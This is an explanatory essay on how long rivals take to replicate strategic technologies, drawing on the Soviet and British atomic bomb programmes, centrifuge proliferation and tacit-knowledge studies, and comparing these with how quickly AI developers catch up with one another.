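# What makes rivals slow or quick to replicate a strategic technology, and how AI compares

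## What is a replication lag, and what could make it short or long?

When a state or firm first builds a technology of great military or economic value, its rivals usually try to build it too. The replication lag is the time between the technology's first working demonstration and a rival's demonstration of comparable performance. This lag has ranged from months to decades. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb a little over four years after the United States did.

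Trade economics has a similar idea. Posner (1961), in *International trade and technical change*, asked why countries with much the same land, labour and capital trade manufactured goods. Part of his answer was that when one country invents something, the others need time to learn how to make it. Wilkins (1974), in *The Role of Private Business in the International Diffusion of Technology*, traces the phrase "international imitation lag" to that paper. Posner used the lag to explain exports, but for a weapon, or anything else its owner may refuse to sell, the lag is how long the owner's monopoly lasts.

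Deciding when a rival has reached "comparable performance" takes some judgement. A first nuclear test happens on a specific date, but there is no obvious date for a chip factory whose yield of good chips rises gradually over two years. The lag to the first good chip will be shorter than the lag to a profitable production line. Lags for different technologies are therefore only roughly comparable.

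### Use, purchase and restraint

A replication lag is different from the time a technology's use takes to spread, which is usually much longer. Wilkins gives the example of machine-made cotton cloth in India. British cloth arrived first, which brought in the product but little else. Some time later, a plant with Indian owners and managers and mostly Indian technicians could make such cloth efficiently. Later still, plants of that kind might supply half of India's output. The wait for the first efficient plant is close to a replication lag, while the wait for half the output measures spread. Figures for spread can look alarming or reassuring if someone mistakes them for lags between rivals. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies and 139 countries over two centuries and estimates an average adoption lag of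 41 years. That average is not a replication lag between rivals, because most of those countries were not in a race and a country can adopt the telephone without being able to build one.

Buying the finished product doesn't end a replication lag either. In another of Wilkins's examples, Kuwait's government spent part of its tax receipts from the Kuwait Oil Company on technology for a desalination plant. The plant supplied water, but it didn't show that Kuwaiti engineers could design the next one. Mixed cases are harder to judge. In the 1890s the Royal Dutch Company pumped oil in the Dutch East Indies under full Dutch ownership and management, but with American drillers. Wilkins suggests asking whether the business would fail, or suffer serious disruption, if the foreign technicians left. That seems a good test for weapons too, since some air forces could not keep their imported jets flying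 for long without the maker's mechanics.

Some rivals never try to copy a technology, so they have no replication lag. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Manhattan Project and the supposed "missile gap" of the 1950s, notes that Nazi Germany decided against a Manhattan-style project, although the people who pushed for the American bomb were convinced that they were racing it. Germany's years without a bomb are therefore weak evidence of how hard the bomb was to copy. Wilkins calls such decisions "priority barriers" and mentions the Soviet government's choice not to make certain consumer goods that it could have made. But a rival that has tried for ten years and not yet succeeded has a lag of at least ten years, and leaving it out of a comparison would make the technology look easier to copy than it is.

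### Where the time goes

A replication lag has four parts: the delay before the rival starts, the time it needs to get the inputs, the time it needs to gain the know-how, and the time it then needs to make the whole thing work. The middle two may overlap.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a rival starts one year after the leader's demonstration. It needs three years to obtain materials and machines, two years to learn the craft, and one more year to get everything working together. If it obtains the inputs and learns the craft at the same time, the lag is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 years. If it can't start learning until the machines arrive, the lag is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7 years. Stolen blueprints that cut the learning from two years to one would shorten the seven-year lag to six years, but they wouldn't shorten the five-year lag, because the rival would still need three years to obtain its materials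 and machines.

Dividing a lag into parts this way doesn't predict how long it will be, because anyone can divide any lag like this after the fact. But it does require someone who thinks a feature of a technology lengthens lags to identify which part gets longer and check whether that part was what delayed the rival.

An entry can also be negative, because a rival may start before the leader has demonstrated anything. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) recounts that Soviet spies were taking American bomb documents during the Second World War, so the first entry for the Soviet Union is negative. Rivals can also acquire know-how early. South Africa sent scientists to American and European laboratories for mostly peaceful nuclear training, and some of what they learned later served a weapons programme. The extreme case is simultaneous invention, in which two or more parties reach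 the same result at about the same time without copying each other, so the lag is close to zero.

### Features of the technology

Five features of a technology might plausibly predict the lag, together with a sixth consideration that has more to do with organisation.

A material bottleneck is a physical input or machine that a rival must have, cannot easily replace and can be denied. It should lengthen the lag because the rival has to find, make or steal the input before the rest of its effort can succeed. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) look beyond scarcity for a concentrated supply that an adversary could cut and a lack of substitutes. They give the example of nitrates in the First World War, which Germany needed for explosives. Chile was the world's main supplier, and the British navy could block shipments. A present-day candidate is the EUV lithography machine,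 which prints chip patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light and which only the Dutch firm ASML sells commercially. Chipmakers use it for leading-edge chips, those made with the most advanced manufacturing process in volume production at the time.

Explicit knowledge is know-how that people can pass on in documents, drawings or files. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain by doing the work and pass on mainly in person. It should lengthen the lag because a rival has to repeat much of the practice. Carrigan gives the example of Iran's centrifuge programme. The engineers had the materials and plenty of written information, yet many of their centrifuges flew apart because technicians assembled the parts without fabric gloves. Traces of sweat and skin from their bare hands were enough to unbalance a rotor spinning 60,000 times a minute or more.

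The missing gloves are a slightly awkward example of tacit knowledge, because "wear gloves" is easy to write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whose definition Carrigan quotes, describe tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Knowledge that merely hasn't been written down stops protecting the leader once somebody writes it down or stumbles on it. Carrigan thinks Iran lost a number of centrifuges for lack of gloves, but probably only weeks of work. Knowledge that is hard or impossible to write down should protect the leader for longer. Aircraft engines may be an example. Ding and Dafoe note that China's defence firms still trailed the best engine makers despite government support, which they attribute to high research costs and steep learning curves.

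Public science should shorten the lag, since a rival who can read the same papers starts with much of the problem solved. Ding and Dafoe consider fundamental medical research, for example, a less strategic asset because its benefits spill over easily to other nations.

A commercial market should shorten the lag too, because selling a technology spreads products, suppliers and trained people beyond the leader's control. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, expects military AI to spread faster, and first-mover advantages to be harder to keep, if commercial work continues to drive AI and military algorithms stay similar to civilian ones. But markets also bring leaders revenue, and a large market could lengthen the lag in industries like those Ding and Dafoe describe, where incumbency and economies of scale raise the barriers to entry.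 The direction of this effect is less certain than that of the others.

A copyable artifact is a product that a rival can duplicate, or can study to learn how to make it. It should shorten the lag by letting the rival skip some of the discovery. How much the rival can skip depends on the artifact. Someone who captures an engine can see the shape of a turbine blade but not how to cast one, while a copied computer file works as well as the original.

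Systems integration means making many specialised parts, and the teams behind them, work together as one reliable system. It should lengthen the lag because the whole system can fail even when every part works on its own. Some scholars think it matters more than any of the five features. It overlaps with tacit knowledge, but a rival could hire every specialist it needs and still lack an organisation that can combine their work. Integration also accounts for much of the spending. Wilkins cites research by Joseph Bower on how spending climbs as a product moves from the laboratory to production, with factories, tools and trained labour the expensive part.

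### The rival matters as well

A technology's replication lag differs for each rival, depending on how badly the rival wants the technology, how much it can spend, what it already knows and how well it spies. Lags are especially hard to compare across strategic technologies, because these attract the most determined rivals. A short lag may mean that the technology was easy to replicate, or that a government would have spent whatever it took.

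The length of the lag depends partly on the rival's absorptive capacity, which is its existing ability to understand, use and build on outside knowledge. Posner argued that a country with no industry comparable to the innovator's would have an infinite learning period, because no entrepreneur there would have the skills, equipment or incentive to reproduce the innovation. Carrigan finds that states that succeeded in building nuclear weapons almost always relied on their own scientists, often after sending the first generation abroad to train. The mass exodus of Soviet weapons scientists to would-be nuclear states that Western governments feared after 1991 never happened.

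Spying and absorptive capacity depend on each other. A spy can bring home explicit knowledge in documents, but someone there has to be able to understand them. The historian David Landes took Europe's long record of industrial espionage as a sign of strength in the spies' home industries: "good innovators make good imitators." *Catching Up and Falling Behind*, a study of how German machine toolmakers learned from American ones, puts more emphasis on the reverse, that firms become good innovators by taking apart foreign machines, studying patents and hiring foreign engineers. If that is right, a rival's absorptive capacity grows during the lag, and its second copy should come faster than its first.

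### AI models and the length of a lead

The AI models discussed here are large networks of simple connected units that learn from examples to produce text, computer code, images or actions on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how they work. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. As the model processes huge amounts of data during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The finished weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can copy them as a file. Compute is the computing power used to develop, train and run models. It comes from specialised chips and is expensive. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars. By early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* put the cost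 of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions.

Downloading an AI model takes far less compute than training one, as *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) points out, and some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A rival without the weights can still try distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. So a trained model is very easy to copy, but training one requires an expensive physical input, compute. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier judged that limited access to compute was the biggest obstacle for developers who wanted to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, followed by limited expertise.

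The frontier is the best capability that any developer has shown at a given date, and a follower's distance behind it can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The clock-time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Suppose a leader reaches level A in January and level B in July, and a follower reaches A in July and B in October. In July, the backward-looking gap is six months, which is the replication lag for A, and the clock-time lead is three months, which is the replication lag for B. Measured AI gaps are mostly backward-looking, because a clock-time lead can only be forecast until the follower reaches that level.

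Much of the argument that a few months' difference in replication lag matters goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources big enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. The lead required changes over time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. A common reply to Bostrom is that AI progress will be continuous and spread over many projects, with trade and theft keeping any single project from getting too far ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo set out that reply, and argued against it, in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019).

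In rough outline, Kokotajlo argued that a 30-year technological lead has probably been enough to dominate since the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, the necessary lead should shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years. He considered leads of that size fairly common, so a leader that hoards its ideas might keep its lead long enough to dominate.

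In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the last step because it treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. If the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is one year ahead. Once everyone gains 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas are worth about five weeks. If every project kept all its discoveries to itself, the leader's lead in ideas would grow fast enough to keep its lead in time constant, just as two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they speed up. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public work, the time lead shrinks sharply as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo still thought that one company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of such a period would probably have enough of a lead. These thresholds are guesses, as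 Kokotajlo says, but the distinction between the two kinds of lead doesn't depend on them, and it makes the share of progress that stays private a central quantity.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), examines when a lead reinforces itself. It models two economic blocs and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the profits buy more hardware. Across thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, some early leads fade as technology diffuses, while others compound until the follower can no longer catch up. AI that speeds up its own improvement is enough to cause this runaway outcome, but it can also occur in the model without such AI. A follower that acts while the gap is small gets much more for its effort than one that acts late. The main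 model assumes that AI works reliably and can perfectly replace human labour, so the simulations don't show which outcome is more likely in the real world. They do show that the outcome depends partly on how fast knowledge reaches the follower, one of the quantities Sytsma varied widely for lack of a firm estimate.

Short leads can matter even if nobody ever dominates. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3 guessed that developers had perhaps six to nine months before others could reproduce their results, and wanted the leaders to use that time to set norms for the field. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states that must trade safety against speed while building a dangerous technology.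 In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead strongly affects who wins.

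## How much time does a scarce material buy the leader?

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither occurs naturally in a usable form. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so a plant has to separate the two by their very small difference in mass. Plutonium forms when uranium is used in a nuclear reactor. Extracting it chemically is much easier than separating two kinds of uranium, but it requires building a reactor and processing dangerously radioactive fuel.

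### What the Manhattan Project spent its money on

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists the spending by site, and *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) calculates each share. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which mainly enriched uranium, accounted for 63% of the total, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, for 21%. Special materials, mostly uranium, accounted for 5%. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4%, as did other research and development. Nearly three-quarters of the money seems to have gone on construction and other one-off costs rather than on running the plants.

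The workforce was also concentrated outside Los Alamos. According to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the project's contractors had 125,310 employees at the peak in June 1944, and about half a million people worked on the project at some point before the war ended. Los Alamos and its related sites never had more than a couple of thousand workers at once. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

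Shares of money and labour don't measure shares of time, though. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that scientific work made up only 8% of the cost, yet no government could have found many more elite physicists during the war, whatever it paid. The United States also spent heavily to save time, pursuing uranium and plutonium bombs together and trying several ways of enriching uranium because nobody knew which would work soon enough. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. A rival willing to rely on plutonium alone could, in principle, have avoided most of the cost.

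### The Soviet programme, 1942 to 1949

The Soviet Union had good nuclear physicists, who were already publishing on chain reactions in 1939. In the autumn of 1941, a Soviet agent obtained the findings of the MAUD committee, a British group that had judged a uranium bomb feasible within a few years. The Soviet government did not act on them at first. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian David Holloway says this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police, suspected a trap. The following sequence comes from Holloway's and Ord's accounts.

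| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September 1942 | Stalin signs a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb is possible. |
| Early 1943 | The physicist Igor Kurchatov takes charge. In March, spies report that a reactor can run without enriched uranium and can make plutonium for a bomb. |
| End of 1944 | Beria takes over the project. It speeds up but stays small. |
| May 1945 | A Soviet mission goes to Germany and finds about 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide. |
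| 20 August 1945 | Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turns the project into a crash programme. |
| October 1945 | Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, supplies a very detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. |
| 1946 | Prospectors find large uranium deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. |
| December 1946 | The first experimental reactor starts up. |
| 1947 | Kurchatov's original target date for a bomb passes. |
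| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests a plutonium bomb. |

Until August 1945, low priority held the Soviet bomb programme back more than anything else. Holloway estimates that it had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945, and in May its leaders asked for only 400 more. The full-scale effort that followed took almost exactly four years.

Uranium was the first worry in those four years. In 1943 the programme had only a couple of tonnes. That could have been enough for a reactor that used heavy water, a rare form of water, to slow neutrons down, but the programme had very little heavy water. A reactor that used graphite instead would need about 50 tonnes of uranium, and in August 1945 nobody in Moscow knew where the uranium would come from. The United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, and American troops had taken some 1,000 tons of uranium oxide out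 of the part of Germany that the Soviet army was about to occupy. Kurchatov thought the 100 tons they missed saved a year in building the first reactor. The shortage eased once the Soviet government searched seriously for ore. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. A state that could put that many people to work, including labour-camp prisoners, could overcome a shortage of ore fairly quickly.

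Building the plants took longer. The experimental reactor started 16 months into the crash programme, and the test came 32 months after that. In between, Soviet engineers had to build production reactors and a plant to extract the plutonium. Trouble with the first production reactor forced them to shut it down for a year, according to Holloway. Uranium enrichment went even worse and yielded no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

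Not knowing the bomb's design can't explain much of the delay, because the Soviet programme had Fuchs's description for almost four years before the test. The Americans had no description to copy, yet they needed less than three years from September 1942, when their project got top priority. The devastation of Soviet industry in the war accounts for some of the difference. Wellerstein notes that the official American account, published in August 1945, was full of physics but left out the hard chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. So the Soviets spent some of the "construction" time learning how to build and run the plants.

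### How much time the spies saved

Historians' estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project are fairly close. Holloway believes it saved months or even years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate for a Soviet bomb without espionage, implying a saving of two or three years. Ord reports a usual estimate of one to two years. He cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who puts it at two, mainly because Soviet physicists learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945.

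Rhodes ties the value of the spying to the material. Soviet physicists had wrongly concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which seemed to put reactors out of reach. The spies' reports corrected the mistake and pointed to a second, easier way of getting fissile material. Without that route, the first Soviet bomb would have had to wait for enriched uranium, which arrived in 1951. The enrichment plants might have been ready sooner, though, if the programme had depended on them.

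Spying helped Soviet scientists avoid false starts more than it reduced their work. Kurchatov could not reveal where the information came from, so he presented it in seminars as promising ideas. Colleagues who knew nothing of the spying then did the research themselves, which they could do only because they were already skilled researchers. The estimates may still shift a little as more evidence emerges. Historians identified a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only about 70 years later (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019).

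Even without spies, the American monopoly would have been shorter than many in Washington assumed. In a foreword to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), Colonel Raymond Franck of the US Air Force Academy writes that early Cold War policy was based on the assumption that the Soviet Union was about a decade away from a usable weapon. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a more accurate estimate of five years from 1946, which is close to the date historians now give for a Soviet bomb without espionage. But the physicist Arthur Compton said in 1948 that 1952 was the earliest likely date and that 1970 would be no surprise.

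### A bomb on paper

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California ran a secret study to help the Pentagon estimate how many more countries might get the bomb. The Nth Country Experiment tested whether a few capable physicists with no weapons experience could produce a credible design from unclassified sources alone. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how Livermore picked three young physicists who had finished their doctorates and knew almost nothing about nuclear weapons. They began in the university library, where they found a lot of useful material that the US government had released to promote peaceful nuclear energy. When they wanted to test something, they described the test in writing, and anonymous weapons designers calculated the result and sent it back.

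The three worked part-time for three years and handed in their design in 1967. Officials then had them lecture on it at government agencies before anyone told them whether it was any good. Eventually a Livermore designer said it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as Hiroshima.

Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was fissile material and not scientific know-how. The experiment is good evidence that a few clever people could get past the design stage, at least on paper, but it couldn't measure how hard it was to get fissile material, because the three physicists never had to obtain any. Nobody built the weapon either. The verdict was an expert's opinion of a document, which may leave out the tacit knowledge that people need to turn a design into a working device. The physicists also had help that a small country would lack, since experienced designers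 told them how their tests would have turned out.

A country with plutonium may still struggle to build a working bomb. American intelligence agencies had assumed since the 1990s that North Korea had one or two, because it had plutonium and the remaining steps looked easy, but the country's first nuclear test, in 2006, largely failed.

### What makes a bottleneck last

How long a scarce input holds rivals back seems to depend on whether they can use a substitute, how many suppliers there are, how visible the rivals' purchases are, and how long it takes to build a new source. The same questions apply to AI chips.

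The United States and Britain bought up the rich deposits of uranium ore, but low-grade ore is so common that, in Ord's view, nobody could have controlled the supply for long. Fissile material was a much stronger bottleneck. A bomb needs either enriched uranium or plutonium, and most countries that have wanted a bomb have tried to get both. No government would openly sell either for use in weapons. In the 1940s the plants that made them were also enormous, took years to build and were difficult to hide.

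A rival's visible effort gives the leader time to react. Israeli aircraft bombed Syria's secret reactor in 2007, while it was still under construction. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel shopped for nuclear equipment so blatantly in the 1980s that foreign governments had begun to notice by the end of the decade.

### Centrifuges and the Khan network

The gas centrifuge made enrichment plants much smaller. It spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 tends to collect near the wall. American, British and Soviet teams all tried centrifuges during the war and gave up. Afterwards, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got them working by making fairly minor changes that relied on existing engineering. Ord puts their efficiency at about 50 times that of other methods. Part of the original bottleneck was therefore not knowing how to make a better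 method work, and the leader had paid for huge plants that later states did not need.

American officials worried early on that gas centrifuges could help nuclear weapons spread. National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* quotes a report by Union Carbide, a government contractor, which found that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. The company thought even a relatively underdeveloped country could build one, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly. Iran's centrifuge programme later ran in secret for more than 15 years before outsiders exposed it in August 2002, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

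Kemp, who studied the history of about 20 national programmes, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly every state can now make basic centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled parts. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports a count of 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In Kemp's view, the technical barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools came to match what had once been state of the art. Kemp accepts that export controls still make the job harder.

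The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan offered states a way to skip much of that work. In early 2004, Khan admitted to running a smuggling ring that, according to Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, had supplied centrifuges to at least three countries. Iran, Libya and North Korea bought his nuclear technology. This looks like the end of the bottleneck, since a private seller was now offering blueprints and the equipment that governments had tried to deny these states.

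Khan's network made the equipment much easier to get, but getting the fissile material remained hard, at least for Libya and Iran. Libya bought everything Khan had to offer, but a US government report in 2005 found that it could not assemble what it had bought and make it work. After Libya gave up its programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Iran, which had also started with foreign blueprints and parts, needed about 25 years before it began to accumulate uranium enriched to 20%, which is well below weapons grade.

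### Why later programmes were slower

The example of the Libyan crates comes from *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012), where Hymans objects more broadly to explaining nuclear delays by technology. He finds that later programmes were slower even though scarce materials and secret knowledge had become easier to get, which is the reverse of what we would expect if those set the pace. All seven dedicated nuclear weapons projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, only three had succeeded by 2012, taking about 17 years on average.

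Hymans blames bad management. Nuclear projects need large numbers of skilled people to cooperate and to report problems honestly, and rulers who bully their scientists get neither. In Iraq, for example, Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team in 1987 how long the first machine would take. The scientist thought it would take two years but was frightened enough to say one, and Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush that followed, an expensive rotor cracked on its first test. Iraq spent about $1 billion over roughly ten years and produced no highly enriched uranium.

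China had far less money than Iraq, and Mao was at least as disruptive a ruler as Saddam, yet China tested a bomb nine years after starting. Hymans credits the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who put expertise ahead of political loyalty, and the Communist Party, which restrained Mao until the bomb was finished. In Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, the states that failed had a higher average income per head at the start than the states that succeeded, so lack of money doesn't explain the general pattern either.

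The obvious alternative explanation for the slowdown is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which brought inspections and export controls. Hymans answers that these were feeble until the early 1990s, and that inspectors and Western intelligence services completely missed Iraq's huge project until the 1991 Gulf War. The slowdown had started some 20 years earlier. This answer is good for Iraq but weaker for Iran. *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that inspections, sanctions, sabotaged parts and the killing of scientists all contributed to Iran's delay.

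The 17-year average also calls for some caution because it covers only three countries. One of them, North Korea, took 29 years by the dates in Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, and the average falls to about 11 years without North Korea. South Africa's project, which also began after 1970, was efficient even by Hymans's standards.

The best reply comes from Kemp, who says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that most countries able to build a bomb have chosen not to. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never went on to weapons. Hymans counts only states that pursued a bomb, so if well-run states mostly lost interest after 1970, the later group would consist largely of badly run ones. The slowdown would then reflect which states were still trying, and would be weak evidence of how long a competent state would need. Hymans would accept part of this, since in his account too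 the change came when the typical bomb-seeker became a developing country with weak institutions. They disagree mainly about how common competence is. Kemp thinks that poor organisation clearly stopped Libya and possibly Iraq, but will stop only a small subset of future programmes. Hymans expects it to hinder most developing countries that try.

The pre-1970 bomb projects are probably the best guide to how long the need for fissile material delays a determined, well-organised state. The Soviet Union took four years from the start of its crash programme, France a little over five from its decision to build a bomb, China nine and India ten. The lags behind the United States were longer because most of these countries started late. China tested its bomb 19 years after the United States did, but it had been working on one for less than half of that time.

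## Can nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Early bomb programmes learned how to design a weapon while they were still building the plants to make fissile material, so the time they took doesn't show how much the unwritten part of the skill mattered. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) approached that question by asking whether countries that can build the bomb could lose the ability. They argued that they could, and that this would, in a qualified sense, uninvent the weapons. This went against conventional wisdom. One group of American defence scholars had compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo.

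### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Designing and building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. People pass tacit knowledge on by working together, and it decays if nobody practises it.
3. If design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge might vanish.
4. Anyone who wanted the weapons after that would partly have to reinvent them, even with all the old drawings and instructions.

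Nobody has seen step 3 happen to a whole nuclear arsenal, so it remains a prediction. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints the article almost unchanged. The article's evidence mostly concerns step 1 and comes from wartime Los Alamos, interviews with weapons designers and the record of how other countries got the bomb.

### Collins and the laser builders

The idea that such skill travels with people owes a lot to the sociologist Harry Collins. In *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he studied laboratories that were trying to build a gas laser called the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and kept it secret for two years. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later visited the North American laboratories they had learned from. The laser was small, its equipment cost only £500 to £2,000,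 and it was easy to tell whether it worked.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Even then, their first attempts often failed. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

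The successful laboratories could not tell the others exactly what to do, because they did not fully understand their own lasers. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins says that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor, a heavy component, on the bench. That made the wire between it and the top electrode too long, and the laser wouldn't work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Advice could also be too strict. One laboratory gave others the impression that they had to machine the electrodes very precisely, which one British team found impossible. Another British team got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly into shape, and an American team did so with aluminium banister rail.

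As with the need for gloves in Iran's centrifuge programme, nobody had yet written down the need for a short wire. Secrecy was another obstacle. One Canadian scientist told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you've done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Personal contact mattered less to the strongest rivals. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

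### What the designers said

Some of the physicists who began the Manhattan Project expected bomb design to be simple. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi repeat Edward Teller's story that the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised him against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The basic idea was in place by early 1943, but turning it into a working weapon took two more years and a large organisation, mostly because of engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

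MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories, most of them American, to find out whether design still depended on unwritten skill. By then the laboratories had large computer programs that simulated an explosion. The designers regarded these as approximations and called a prediction "pretty good" if a test's explosive power came within 25% of it. Knowing when to trust the program took what they called judgement, which new designers acquired by working alongside older ones. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried and failed to put everything into a classified textbook.

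The designers had a motive for saying this. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and it helped their case if only tests could train good judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem, but reply that the few staff who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend their programs. A harder problem is that almost everyone they interviewed had worked on advanced weapons, which have small margins for error. Simpler weapons allow more error, so the interviews are weaker evidence of what a country needs for its first bomb.

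### Why Britain needed until 1952

Britain had more help from experienced people than any other country that followed the United States. Two refugee physicists there, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had argued in 1940 that a bomb was feasible. More than 20 members of a British mission later worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. An American law ended the collaboration in 1946, and in 1947 Britain started its own project to copy the American plutonium bomb. The mission had left its written records behind, so its former members wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Klaus Fuchs remembered the most because he had been spying for the Soviet Union.

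The British tested their bomb in October 1952, after five years. The original had taken the Americans three.

The Los Alamos veterans could list the bomb's components clearly but knew much less about how to make them. Their knowledge of how to work plutonium metal, for example, was sketchy. They had worked in many different divisions, but even together they had not covered everything the laboratory did. They also had to repeat experiments because the detailed numerical results were still at Los Alamos. A plan from November 1944 assumed that fewer than 400 staff could handle all of Britain's atomic research, including reactors. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, with over 1,000 of them working only on weapons.

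The British could not stick to the American design either. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon and wanted to finish assembly in flight. Then they began to worry that this might set off an accidental chain reaction. In September 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, reluctantly changed the heart of the design, and the team changed it again in mid-1951. Each change took them further from a bomb they knew had worked. They solved some serious problems only at the last moment.

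Lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of the five years. The missing experimental results were explicit knowledge, and the new design came from a decision about safety. Other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff, and Britain had less to spend on making fissile material than the United States. Still, some 20 people, including several of the best physicists at Los Alamos, could not bring all of the laboratory's knowledge home.

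### Other programmes

By the dates MacKenzie and Spinardi give, Britain wasn't clearly faster at developing nuclear weapons than countries that had no personal contact. It should have been if personal contact were the main factor.

| Programme | Start | First test | Help with weapon design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description of the American bomb, but nobody who had worked on it |
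| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Los Alamos veterans and the manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None that MacKenzie and Spinardi could find |
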